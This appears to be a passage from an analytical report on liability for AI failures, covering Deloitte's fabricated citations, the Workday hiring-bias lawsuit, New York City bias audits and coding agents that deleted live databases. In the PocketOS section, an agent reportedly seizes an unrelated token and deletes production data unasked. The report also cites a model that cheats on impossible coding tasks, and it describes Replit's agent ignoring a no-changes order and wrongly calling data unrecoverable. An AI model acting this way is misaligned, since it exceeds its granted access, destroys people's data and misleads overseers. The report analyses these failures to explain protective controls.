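Fortune (2025) reported that Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, spotted the errors and alerted the media. A journalist contacted the department on 22 August. Deloitte replied to the department the same day that the errors were limited to footnotes and the reference list, and supplied corrected references. It did not mention AI. In one case, Deloitte replaced a non-existent article about social security with a real one about the structure of the Australian Information Commissioner's office, which is hard to explain as the correction of a garbled title.

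On 2 September Deloitte told the Department of Finance, which oversees government purchasing, that AI tools had caused the errors and that the employment department knew this. But in correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), deputy secretary Tania Rishniw wrote that Deloitte had "at no point" told the department that AI was the cause. Rishniw added that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use, and demanded that it return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte repaid this amount, about 22% of the contract price.

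The department was not very open either. When it published the corrected report in October, it mentioned only "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, found that more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes had been deleted. The new methodology section disclosed the approved code-analysis tool, which was not the one Deloitte had blamed for the false citations. The department replaced the report again in February 2026 to make further corrections (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*, 2025).

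Looking up each source would have caught the invented works. At five minutes each, checking the report's 141 numbered footnotes would take about 12 hours and cost roughly A$2,400 at A$200 an hour. Reading the court order would have exposed the false quotation. The department checked links shortly before delivery, and an official reported broken ones in 11 footnotes as "formatting issues". This check missed the invented books and articles because they had no links.

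Deloitte had most of the controls that a survey would cover: an approved tool, staff training, a disclosure policy and a rule that people review AI output. Its explanations of why they failed do not quite agree. The September letter describes a review that missed some errors. In an October apology (Deloitte, 2025), chief executive Joanne Gorton accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Timing probably contributed, as did the team's view of the task as formatting. The team used the tools after the main work was finished, and the department's timetable gave Deloitte one day for edits and formatting. The approval process had concentrated on the code analysis, which seemed riskier.

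OpenAI could have made its models less prone to inventing sources, and Deloitte could have removed an old model such as GPT-3.5 Turbo from MyAssist, but Deloitte would still have needed to check the output. Developers commonly disclaim the accuracy of their models' output, so Deloitte was unlikely to recover the refund from OpenAI.

### Whether the penalties deter

Most of the C$812 award refunded Moffatt's overpayment, so Air Canada's only extra costs were C$161 in interest and fees, plus staff time and bad publicity. If a chatbot saved an airline C$5 each time it handled a conversation in place of an employee, the airline would recover the C$161 in 33 conversations and the whole award in 163. Few customers will spend 15 months pursuing C$650. If a hundred received the same false answer and one sued, the airline would keep the other 99 overpayments. Awards like this give an airline little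 financial reason to pay for a C$2,000 test, though embarrassing headlines might give it one.

Deloitte's refund was about 40 times the estimated cost of checking the footnotes, so skipping the check saves money only if the chance of paying the refund is below about 2.5%. A firm that made this calculation would probably check. But the employee formatting citations the day before a deadline does not pay the refund, and finding the errors took a specialist who knew the literature.

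The threat of losing future work is much larger. The Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026) lists government consultancy contracts of A$2 million or more that were active in the second half of 2025. Four of Deloitte's contracts listed there total A$26.8 million, and the largest is with the Department of Finance itself. In 2024 the department suspended another supplier, McNair yellowSquares, from the panel through which Deloitte had won its review. McNair strengthened its training and data checks, and the suspension ended after a year. McNair's misconduct did not involve AI, but the suspension seems to have changed how the company worked. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that by December 2025 Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place as an approved supplier.

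Customers do not always want to punish a supplier whose errors also embarrass them. According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, Deloitte cited fake studies under real researchers' names in a provincial healthcare report in Canada. Brake (2026), in *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI*, reports that Deloitte helped write the government's response to the press investigation.

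Western Australia has been tougher. It paid Deloitte A$166,000 for a study on merging three universities, which turned out to contain invented references. This time Deloitte had disclosed in the report that it used generative AI, but that did not prevent the errors. Critics pointed out the problems on Reddit, and the state at first asked only for corrections. It asked for its money back after Guardian Australia found that the report gave A$399 million as the total of two costs that add up to A$659 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*). The study is dated 2025, so Deloitte may have written it before the federal refund, and the case does not prove that the refund failed to deter. In November 2026 the state suspended Deloitte from government work, according to Cedar News' *Debacle Reported by Deloitte suspended by WA government after AI* (2026). A suspension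 can hurt a consultancy more than a refund because it puts all its work for that customer at risk, not just the fee for one job.

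## Hiring software and the Workday lawsuit

Air Canada and Deloitte each paid for false output that reached their own customers. Derek Mobley's lawsuit over hiring software could instead make a vendor pay damages for discrimination in other companies' hiring. Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers. After almost four years, no court has decided whether the software discriminated against anyone, but the judge has made several rulings on who could be liable if it did.

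### How the software sorts applicants

An applicant clicks on a job advertisement, lands on a page of the employer's website that runs on Workday's platform, and uploads a CV. If the employer has switched on Candidate Skills Match, the software extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". This description comes from Workday's answers in the case, quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The lawsuit also covers Spotlight and Fetch, two features from HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Spotlight measures how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to reconsider.

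Workday maintains that its AI cannot reject anyone without some participation by the employer. But a grade can have the same effect as a rejection. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the recruiter has time to read 50 applications. If more than 50 are graded "strong" and the recruiter starts with those, an applicant graded "fair" has no chance of an interview.

The employer writes the job posting, chooses which features to switch on, decides how much weight recruiters give the grades, and makes the offer. But Chang (2026) points out in *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay in Stanford Law Review Online, that employers can neither inspect the vendor's proprietary decision rules nor supervise them as they operate. An employer might not know, for example, whether the software marks down a CV with a gap for medical leave. An employer that has recorded applicants' sex can still compare how many men and women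 receive each grade.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths test

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination at work. Intentional discrimination means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group, regardless of intent. According to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024), a plaintiff claiming disparate impact must show a significant disparity, identify the specific practice, and show that the practice caused the disparity. In a race or sex case, the defendant can still win by proving that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business, unless the plaintiff identifies a less discriminatory alternative that would work as well.

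Federal guidelines from 1978 offer a rule of thumb for the size of the disparity. Under the four-fifths test, a selection rate for one group below 80% of the rate for the most successful group is generally evidence of adverse impact. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for a job, and the software passes 180 of the men and 84 of the women to a recruiter:

- The selection rate for men is 180 ÷ 600 = 30%.
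- The selection rate for women is 84 ÷ 400 = 21%.
- The ratio is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70, which is below 0.80.

The software would have had to pass 96 women, 12 more than it did, to reach four-fifths.

Now suppose the employer hires 18 of the men and 12 of the women, which is 3% of each group. The women whom the software screened out may still have a claim, because the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced overall result does not excuse a discriminatory stage within the process. An employer that checks only its final hires would miss the problem.

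The test works badly for very small and very large samples. If an employer selects five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.60, but selecting one more woman would bring it to 0.80, so the gap could easily be chance. If a vendor's software advances 30% of 100,000 men and 25% of 100,000 women, the ratio is 0.83 and the software passes the test, even though it advances 5,000 fewer women, a gap that is almost certainly not chance. The problem with large samples matters more for vendors than for employers, because only a vendor is likely to have samples that large.

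### From Mobley's complaint to the latest filings

Mobley is Black, is over 40 and has anxiety and depression. Mobley's CV lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could indicate both race and age. According to the complaint, Mobley applied to the company Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Mobley also applied for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements matched the work Mobley was already doing there on contract. These are allegations, and a judge ruling on a defendant's request to dismiss a case assumes they are true and considers only whether they add up to a plausible claim.

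Judge Rita Lin dismissed the original complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley rewrite it. In July 2024 she allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' legal agent. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She also rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because such agencies find candidates for employers, and Mobley had found the jobs without Workday's help.

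In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California preliminarily certified a nationwide age discrimination collective action, in which people with similar claims can opt in to sue together. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied since September 2020. The standard at this stage is low. The plaintiffs needed substantial allegations of a common policy, and certification only means that other applicants receive notice of the case. Judge Lin found such a policy in the use of Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants, and two months later added the HiredScore features to the collective's scope.

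The most quoted number in the case, about 1.1 billion applications, is a poor measure of how many people the AI affected, mainly because one person can send hundreds of applications and many employers on the platform never switched on the AI features. Accounts also differ on what the number counts. Chang describes it as the number of applications processed, but according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Workday said it was the number rejected. The two counts would be fairly close, because most applications fail. According to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs cite testimony that Workday's platform handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications.

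The case moved quickly in 2026, mostly against Workday. Lin ruled that the federal age discrimination statute protects job applicants as well as employees. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* dates this ruling to 6 March. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that on 1 June Workday won a ruling that attorney-client privilege protects its bias-testing data, so the plaintiffs cannot obtain it.

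On 22 June Lin allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, including claims by people who live elsewhere. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Lin also held that a legal agent is directly liable under that statute for its own conduct, so the plaintiffs need not first prove that the employer is liable. In the same decision, Lin dismissed one plaintiff's new race claim and the new argument that Workday is liable as an employer because it uses the tools in its own hiring. The plaintiffs had not asked for permission to add either.

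On 27 March, three weeks after the age ruling, Workday asked permission to appeal it immediately. Lin refused in July because an appeal would not "materially advance the ultimate termination of the litigation", according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify class actions as well, alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. This time the plaintiffs must meet a more demanding standard and support their claims with evidence.

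### Can a vendor be the employer's legal agent?

The case against Workday depends on one word in the statutes. The argument, combining Lin's rulings with Chang's defence of them, has five premises:

1. The federal statutes on race, sex, age and disability discrimination apply to an "employer", and each defines that word to include "any agent" of an employer.
2. Congress did not define "agent". In *Nationwide v. Darden* (1992) the Supreme Court held that courts should give an undefined term like this its established meaning in common law, the body of law that judges have built up case by case.
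3. At common law a legal agent acts on another's behalf and subject to the other's control, with the consent of both.
4. Employers hand over part of their hiring to Workday, whose software does more than apply their criteria mechanically, because it helps determine who advances.
5. Nothing in the statutes distinguishes between handing a task to software and handing it to a person.

If all five hold, Workday counts as an employer and answers for its own discrimination, even if nobody sues the company that was hiring.

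Lin supports the last premise with *Spirt* (1982), in which a federal appeals court held a benefits administrator liable for using mortality tables that gave men higher pensions. Lin observes that if software were exempt, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation. That reasoning is persuasive, since the women would have lost the same money either way.

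Premise 4 is a question of fact, and so far the plaintiffs have only alleged it. Lin contrasts Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by birthdate and discard those over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not a legal agent because the employer made the decision. Chang extends this contrast into a scale based on how much weight the software's output carries. A vendor is a legal agent if its software rejects people before any human looks at them or if recruiters almost never override its recommendations, but not if it only supplies a searchable database. On this test, Workday could be a legal agent for some customers and not for others.

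Premise 3 is the hardest to defend, because an employer that cannot see how the software chooses may not control it. Workday would then look like an independent contractor, which does a job by its own methods, and might fall outside the statutes. Chang answers that the law requires only the right to control, which an employer can have without using it. A lawyer, for instance, is the client's legal agent even though the client does not direct the lawyer's professional judgement. Employers can reconfigure Workday's features, audit the results, override individual decisions or end the contract. Chang calls the arrangement "Functional Control Inversion".

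This answer is only partly convincing. The power to override a decision resembles an employer's control over a human recruiter. But a customer can stop using almost any product, including Lin's spreadsheet, so the right to end the contract does not distinguish a legal agent from any other supplier. The argument therefore still depends mostly on premise 4.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, had earlier held that individual supervisors are not personally liable, partly because their employers already control them closely. Lin distinguished Workday because its customers allegedly control it less tightly. The theory therefore works only if employers control Workday enough to make it their legal agent, but not so much that suing it would be redundant. A recruitment firm that screens candidates for a client would probably meet both conditions, but the Ninth Circuit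 has not decided whether a software vendor does.

Workday's public defence does not help it much on this point. A spokesperson told HR Dive that customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes". If true, this undermines the claim that employers delegated hiring decisions to Workday, but it also means that employers have the control that premise 3 requires.

Lin also gives a practical reason for the theory. At a hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that, without telling employers, knowingly sells them a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Without liability for legal agents, nobody would be liable. The example supports the theory less strongly for disparate impact, the claim still in the case, because an employer can be liable for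 that without knowing how the software works. But in practice, without agent liability, Mobley would have had to sue a hundred employers separately, each over one rejection, and could hardly have shown a pattern in any of those cases.

### Workday's objections

Workday has also attacked the legal basis of the case. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to government agencies when a statute is ambiguous. Workday argued that this removed the basis for letting job applicants bring disparate impact claims about age. Lin rejected that argument in March 2026, HR Dive reported. Chang expects defendants to make the same argument against the legal-agent theory and thinks it should fail, because Lin relied on the words of the statutes and not on guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination. Chang seems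 right about Lin's orders. The Commission withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025, and an executive order that April told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, so private plaintiffs now have to do most of the enforcement.

Workday's stronger objections are about evidence. In its November filings, as Bot Mutiny summarises them, Workday argues there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people in the collective. Fewer than one in five of the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations had enabled one of the disputed AI features (112 had, and nearly 500 had not). Applicants reported the same outcome, rejection or silence, from both groups of employers. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

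If these points are accurate, they seriously weaken the collective action, but they do not show that the software is fair. Most applicants to any employer are rejected or hear nothing, so finding these outcomes in both groups reveals little about whether older applicants did worse where the AI was on. Answering that would require comparing the grades of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications. Workday says it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, but the plaintiffs cannot see the bias-testing data they asked for because of the June ruling on privilege.

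Mobley's record of rejections is weaker evidence than it first appears, because people who receive good offers stop applying. Those who reach 100 applications are mostly people whom employers keep turning down, for good reasons or bad. Failing 100 times in a row would be rare, happening to about one person in 3,000, if every application had the same 1-in-13 chance of an offer. Lin considered the record enough to make the claim plausible, which was the only question in 2024, but it would not be enough to prove the claim at trial.

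Chang also answers the objection that liability would cripple the software industry, noting that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced this kind of liability for decades and are still in business. The comparison is fair on principle but less fair on scale, since no recruiter screens applicants for more than 11,500 organisations at once.

Other plaintiffs are using a legal argument that avoids the question of control. In January 2026 applicants sued Eightfold AI, whose software recommends candidates to recruiters, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law. The federal act regulates companies that compile reports on people for decisions about credit or employment, and lets those people see and dispute the reports. If a court agrees that Eightfold's output is such a report, applicants could see the output about them without first proving discrimination.

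### California's rules and the employer's incentives

California has largely settled the legal-agent question under its own law. Regulations in force since October 2025 define an agent as anyone who acts on an employer's behalf to carry out a function that employers traditionally exercise, including through an automated decision system. The definition has no separate control requirement, so the difficulty with premise 3 mostly disappears. The agreement between Lin, the regulators and the plaintiffs' lawyers may be partly imitation, because the regulators finished their rules after Lin's 2024 order and the plaintiffs wrote their latest complaint after both. It may therefore be weaker evidence that the theory is sound than Chang believes, who treats it as strong evidence on the grounds that the three drafted their texts independently.

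California's rules also require employers to keep data from these systems for four years, and they make testing for bias, or failure to test, relevant to a discrimination claim. This gives companies a reason to test and to disclose the results. Workday's win on privilege suggests that a company can keep bad results secret by testing through its lawyers, but a company that does so will struggle to rely on good results while withholding the rest.

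Vendor liability would pressure the company best able to fix a faulty algorithm. Workday can test on far larger samples than any single employer can, and one correction reaches every customer that uses the feature. But the employer writes the job posting and decides whether recruiters will read only the "strong" applications. Those choices can also cause a disparity, and the employer remains legally responsible for its own hiring whether or not the vendor is also liable.

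An employer may care less about a risk if it expects someone else to pay for it. Suppose an employer expects discrimination claims over its screening to cost $40,000 a year on average, and a $10,000 annual test would halve that. If the employer bears the whole cost, the test saves it $20,000 in claims and is worthwhile. If applicants usually sue the vendor, and the vendor bears three-quarters of the cost, the test saves the employer only $5,000, and it will probably not test. Contracts can change these shares, and Chang notes that vendors and employers already negotiate indemnities for such claims.

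Chang's scale creates another odd incentive. If recruiters rubber-stamp the software's recommendations, the vendor becomes a legal agent and shares the liability. If they weigh each application properly, the vendor may drop out of the case, leaving the employer as the only defendant. The vendor therefore has a reason to push its customers to review applications properly, and could look for recruiters who never override a grade. The employer has a weaker incentive, although careful review should reduce the number of people with a claim.

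Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Like California's AB 316, it rules out blaming the software, but it does not help applicants find out that software was involved.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City tried to give applicants that information with Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. The law prohibits employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Employers are responsible for complying, although vendors often arrange the audit.

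The auditor calculates impact ratios, like the 0.70 in the example above, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, though it risks a lawsuit under other laws. The law also doesn't require auditors to examine age or disability, so even a complete set of the required audits would provide no evidence about the age claim in *Mobley*. Several employers may also rely on one audit of their pooled data. The tool could then look fair overall even if one employer's unusual job postings produced a large disparity.

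The law's biggest weakness is its definition of a covered tool. The law applies only if the software's output substantially assists or replaces a person's discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer whose recruiters give equal weight to the software's grade, the CV and the cover letter does not need an audit. The employer decides for itself whether its recruiters work this way, and does not have to publish or explain its decision.

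*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) found that this leaves little on the public record. Its 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

The students found audits for 18 of the 391 employers, or about 5%, but the study does not show what share complied with the law. An employer with no audit on its website might use no screening software, use it in a way that falls outside the definition, have posted the audit somewhere the students did not find, or be breaking the law. Nobody outside the company can tell which, and the researchers named their paper after this problem. The compliance rate would be 60% if 30 of the employers used a covered tool, and 9% if 200 did.

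The published audits are probably not typical either. An employer that sees a poor ratio in a draft audit has a strong reason to decide that its recruiters give the software little weight, because a published ratio of, say, 0.70 would be useful evidence for anyone who wanted to sue.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two about these tools in the law's first two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about such tools did not reach the right place. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. These cases remain potential violations because the auditors, like the students, had difficulty establishing whether a company was using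 a covered tool.

Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law. Rejected applicants don't know that software graded their applications unless the employer sends the required notice, and an employer that skips the audit will probably skip the notice too. Mills puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day, or almost $550,000 a year. If an audit costs $25,000, an employer that considers only the fines would save money by skipping it unless the chance of paying a full year's penalties is above about 5%. There were two complaints in two years, so few employers can have thought the chance was that high.

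The city could remove much of the uncertainty by requiring every large employer to publish either an audit or a signed statement, with reasons, that it uses no covered tool. An inspector could check the statement against the vendor's records of which features the employer had switched on.

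## A coding agent's deletion of PocketOS's data

On 24 April 2026, a single request deleted the customer data of PocketOS, a small software company. Everyone agrees on which request it was, whereas the discrimination alleged against Workday is still unproven and would have built up over years of applications. People disagree about who should have stopped the request, and the most widely read account overstates how much data PocketOS permanently lost.

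Rental firms, mostly in car rental, use PocketOS's software to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. PocketOS used Cursor, a coding tool whose agent can edit files and run commands, to work on that software. Cursor was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic was the developer, Cursor the integrator and PocketOS the deployer. A fourth company, Railway, hosted PocketOS's database and had no part in supplying the AI.

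### From a login problem to a deleted database

The fullest account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which Crane posted on X the day after the deletion. It gives this sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the software where programmers try out changes before customers see them.
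2. It ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with the login details it was using.
3. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
4. It searched for an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
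5. It used the token to send one delete command to Railway's API, the channel through which programs give Railway instructions. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.
6. The volume held the live database. The backups stored with it disappeared too.

The deletion took nine seconds. Nobody watching could have stepped in that fast, so only controls already in place could have helped.

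### What Railway recovered

When Crane posted the account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup and Railway could not say whether it could recover anything newer. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that this account drew more than 6.8 million views. On Sunday 26 April, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, made the stronger claim that the customer "is back up with all their data". PocketOS almost certainly did not lose three months of records permanently, because Crane confirmed the recovery despite having every reason to contradict Railway.

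It is less clear how Railway recovered the data. Abdelwahab describes backups that customers can schedule and "disaster backups" that Railway keeps at another site in case a data centre fails, but does not specify which kind the recovered data came from. The delete command made the backups "look unavailable" in Railway's dashboard, which implies that at least one copy survived where only Railway could reach it. Crane had relied on Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and this matched what PocketOS could see at the time.

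Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. That period began some time after the deletion. Crane says PocketOS went without its recent records for about two days, even though Crane alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of losing the data and received a reply.

In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help recovering a volume deleted on 13 April, 11 days before PocketOS's. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. That reply is hard to reconcile with the PocketOS recovery unless support staff did not normally offer the disaster backups, so a deployer would be unwise to count on them.

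### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed instead of verifying and had "violated every principle I was given". Many headlines presented this as an admission. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation so far, and that agents can be sycophantic. After an upset user, a set of rules and a deleted database, an apology listing the broken rules is the likely continuation, whether or not it describes what led to the command. The model has no reliable access to the process that produced its earlier output.

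One useful clue is that the text quotes a rule against destructive git commands. Crane says this is consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own project rules, so the model probably had the rule in its input. But git is a program for tracking versions of code, and the agent deleted a storage volume through a web request, which the rule did not literally cover. A human programmer would have understood the rule's intention, but rule-writers cannot rely on a model to do so every time.

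The command itself is much better evidence. Crane and Railway both published it, and the two versions match.

### Why an instruction is weaker than an enforced limit

When a company instructs an agent to "never run destructive commands," the model processes that instruction as text, along with the task, the code and any error messages. Training makes the model likely to comply, but unless the company adds other software, nothing checks commands against the rule or blocks those that break it.

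An enforced limit works outside the model. If PocketOS's token had allowed only changes to domains, Railway's server would have rejected the delete command, whatever the model had misunderstood. System prompts, by contrast, are "advisory, not enforcing", as Crane puts it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports how often the model cheated on coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. The model cheated on 50% of them with minimal instructions, and on 23% when explicitly told not to cheat and to report an impossible task. Cheating on a test is different from deleting a database, but the result shows that a clear instruction can greatly reduce misbehavior and still often fail to prevent it.

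Suppose an agent carries out 10,000 tasks a year and, without a rule, one in 5,000 would end in a destructive command, or two a year on average. A rule with the same proportional effect as in Anthropic's test would reduce the average to 0.92, leaving about a 60% chance of at least one destructive command a year.

Enforced limits only work if the agent's requests pass through them. When Prisma's database software detects an agent, it refuses to run its most destructive commands until a human consents. That would not have protected PocketOS's data, because the agent sent its request straight to the host without using a database tool. Prisma itself considers the refusal insufficient and wants systems in which nobody can initiate the catastrophic action. Abdelwahab is less cautious about Railway's own connection for AI tools, claiming that its fixed set of functions makes it impossible for an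 agent to go rogue. At best that is true of agents that use the connection, whereas PocketOS's agent used an ordinary web request and a token it found in a file.

### Who could have prevented the deletion

**Anthropic** knew about the behaviour and could have made it rarer. The system card, published two months before the incident, describes how staff asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub when it was not logged in. The model searched for a login, found a token that belonged to another user, and used it. In another case it found a Slack token and used it to post a message from its user's account. Anthropic also found that the model was less likely than its predecessors to take directly destructive actions. Anthropic adjusted its own coding tool, Claude Code, to curb this behaviour, but that did not help people using Cursor. Anthropic could not have known what PocketOS's token gave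 access to or which volume was live.

**Cursor** was better placed to stop the deletion because its software handles each command before it runs. It could have held back any command that deletes something or uses a login the user never supplied. Its documentation advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying live systems. According to Crane, a Cursor employee had admitted in December 2025 to a critical bug in the mode that is supposed to keep agents from acting without approval. Crane does not say whether PocketOS had set the agent to ask before running commands. If PocketOS had turned that setting off, it bears much of the blame that would otherwise fall on Cursor.

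**Railway** designed the token, the delete command and the backups. Crane complained that every Railway token gives full control. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, restricted to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that Railway's token-creation process had steered PocketOS towards the broadest kind. Both have a point, because the narrower tokens restrict where a program can act but not which actions it can take there, which is the restriction PocketOS needed. A token for managing a live website's domains presumably needs access to the live project, so even a well-chosen Railway token might have allowed the deletion.

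Railway also allowed 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in its dashboard, but no time to undo one made by a program through its API. Abdelwahab explains that customers' automated scripts relied on the API to carry out commands immediately. That is a fair reason not to require confirmation from every script, but it does not explain the lack of an undo period, which would not have interrupted the scripts.

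**PocketOS** left a powerful token in a file that the agent could read. Crane says that nobody at the company knew the token could delete volumes, which is believable given Railway's concession. PocketOS also had no recent backup outside Railway, which is harder to excuse because Railway's documentation contained the warning. A nightly copy with another hosting company would have cost $640 in the first year, assuming four hours of setup at $100 an hour and $20 a month for storage.

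### Which controls would have been enough alone

| Control | What it would have meant for PocketOS | Enough alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: each person or program gets only the permissions its task needs | A token that can change domains and nothing else | Yes, because Railway's server would have refused the command |
| Separation of test and live systems | No login within the agent's reach opens anything live | Yes, but only if the logins are separate as well as the data |
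| Approval for irreversible actions | Railway holds the deletion until a person confirms it through a channel the agent cannot use | Probably, if the person understands the request |
| Independent backups | A nightly copy at another company, under a login the agent cannot reach | Not enough to prevent the outage, but it would have limited the loss to about a day's data |

PocketOS had a separate test environment, but the agent could still reach the live data from it because the token gave access to both. Shared credentials are a common way for this kind of separation to fail.

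Requiring a person's approval doesn't reliably prevent mistaken deletions. If Cursor had asked, "Delete the staging volume?", a busy programmer might well have said yes. The request has to name the live database, so it has to come from software that can check what the volume contains. Approval also slows every deletion, and ISACA's poll suggests that most companies do not have people approve most AI actions in advance. Delayed deletion takes less effort, because somebody only has to notice the loss within 48 hours, and Crane noticed almost immediately.

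A small company that can afford only one of these controls should probably choose the backup. The others work only if someone anticipated how the data might be lost. A copy held elsewhere also helps after a fire, a hack or an employee's mistake.

### SaaStr and the Swedish television season

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that the agent's output afterwards described the deletion as a catastrophic failure. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes, so here too a written instruction failed. The output also stated that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin then restored it, which is another reason to distrust an agent's account of its own mistakes.

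Replit supplied the agent and hosted the database, which made the repair simpler than at PocketOS. It could separate test databases from live ones for all its customers without waiting for another company, and it announced that it would do so within days.

No one has established that the Swedish case was an AI failure. In October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to a server, and that the agent had deleted the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The report, cited in Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season of a Swedish reality show?* (2026), put the loss at hundreds of days of work. The programme director of TV4, the broadcaster, replied that no agent had acted independently and that the cause was the "human factor" and "not AI". *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season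 of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) pointed out that this reply did not rule out AI involvement.

*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and blamed human error, with no AI involved. TV4 is not a neutral party, but its investigation is better evidence than unnamed sources. Whether or not AI was involved, the season was lost because the backup failed. The raw footage survived, so Mastiff could edit the season again.

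### Who bore the losses and what the vendors changed

The deletion first harmed PocketOS's customers. On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

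Railway recovered the data, but the rental firms could not recover the working hours they had lost. If 50 firms each spent ten hours on repairs at $30 an hour, the labor would cost $15,000, more than 20 times the first-year cost of the nightly backup. PocketOS would bear that cost only if it compensated the firms or lost them as customers. Neither the firms nor the people waiting for their cars had a say in which agent PocketOS used or where it kept its tokens.

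PocketOS's chances of compensation from its vendors depend largely on its contracts with them, which may cap their liability. EU product liability law would not cover a loss of business data. Crane contacted lawyers before the data was recovered, but afterwards wrote about working with Railway to improve its tools.

In the SaaStr case, Lemkin, who was trying out the tool, bore most of the loss, and Replit offered a refund. The loss of the television season forced Mastiff to do a second edit and pushed TV4's November launch into 2027. Their contract presumably determines who pays for the extra work.

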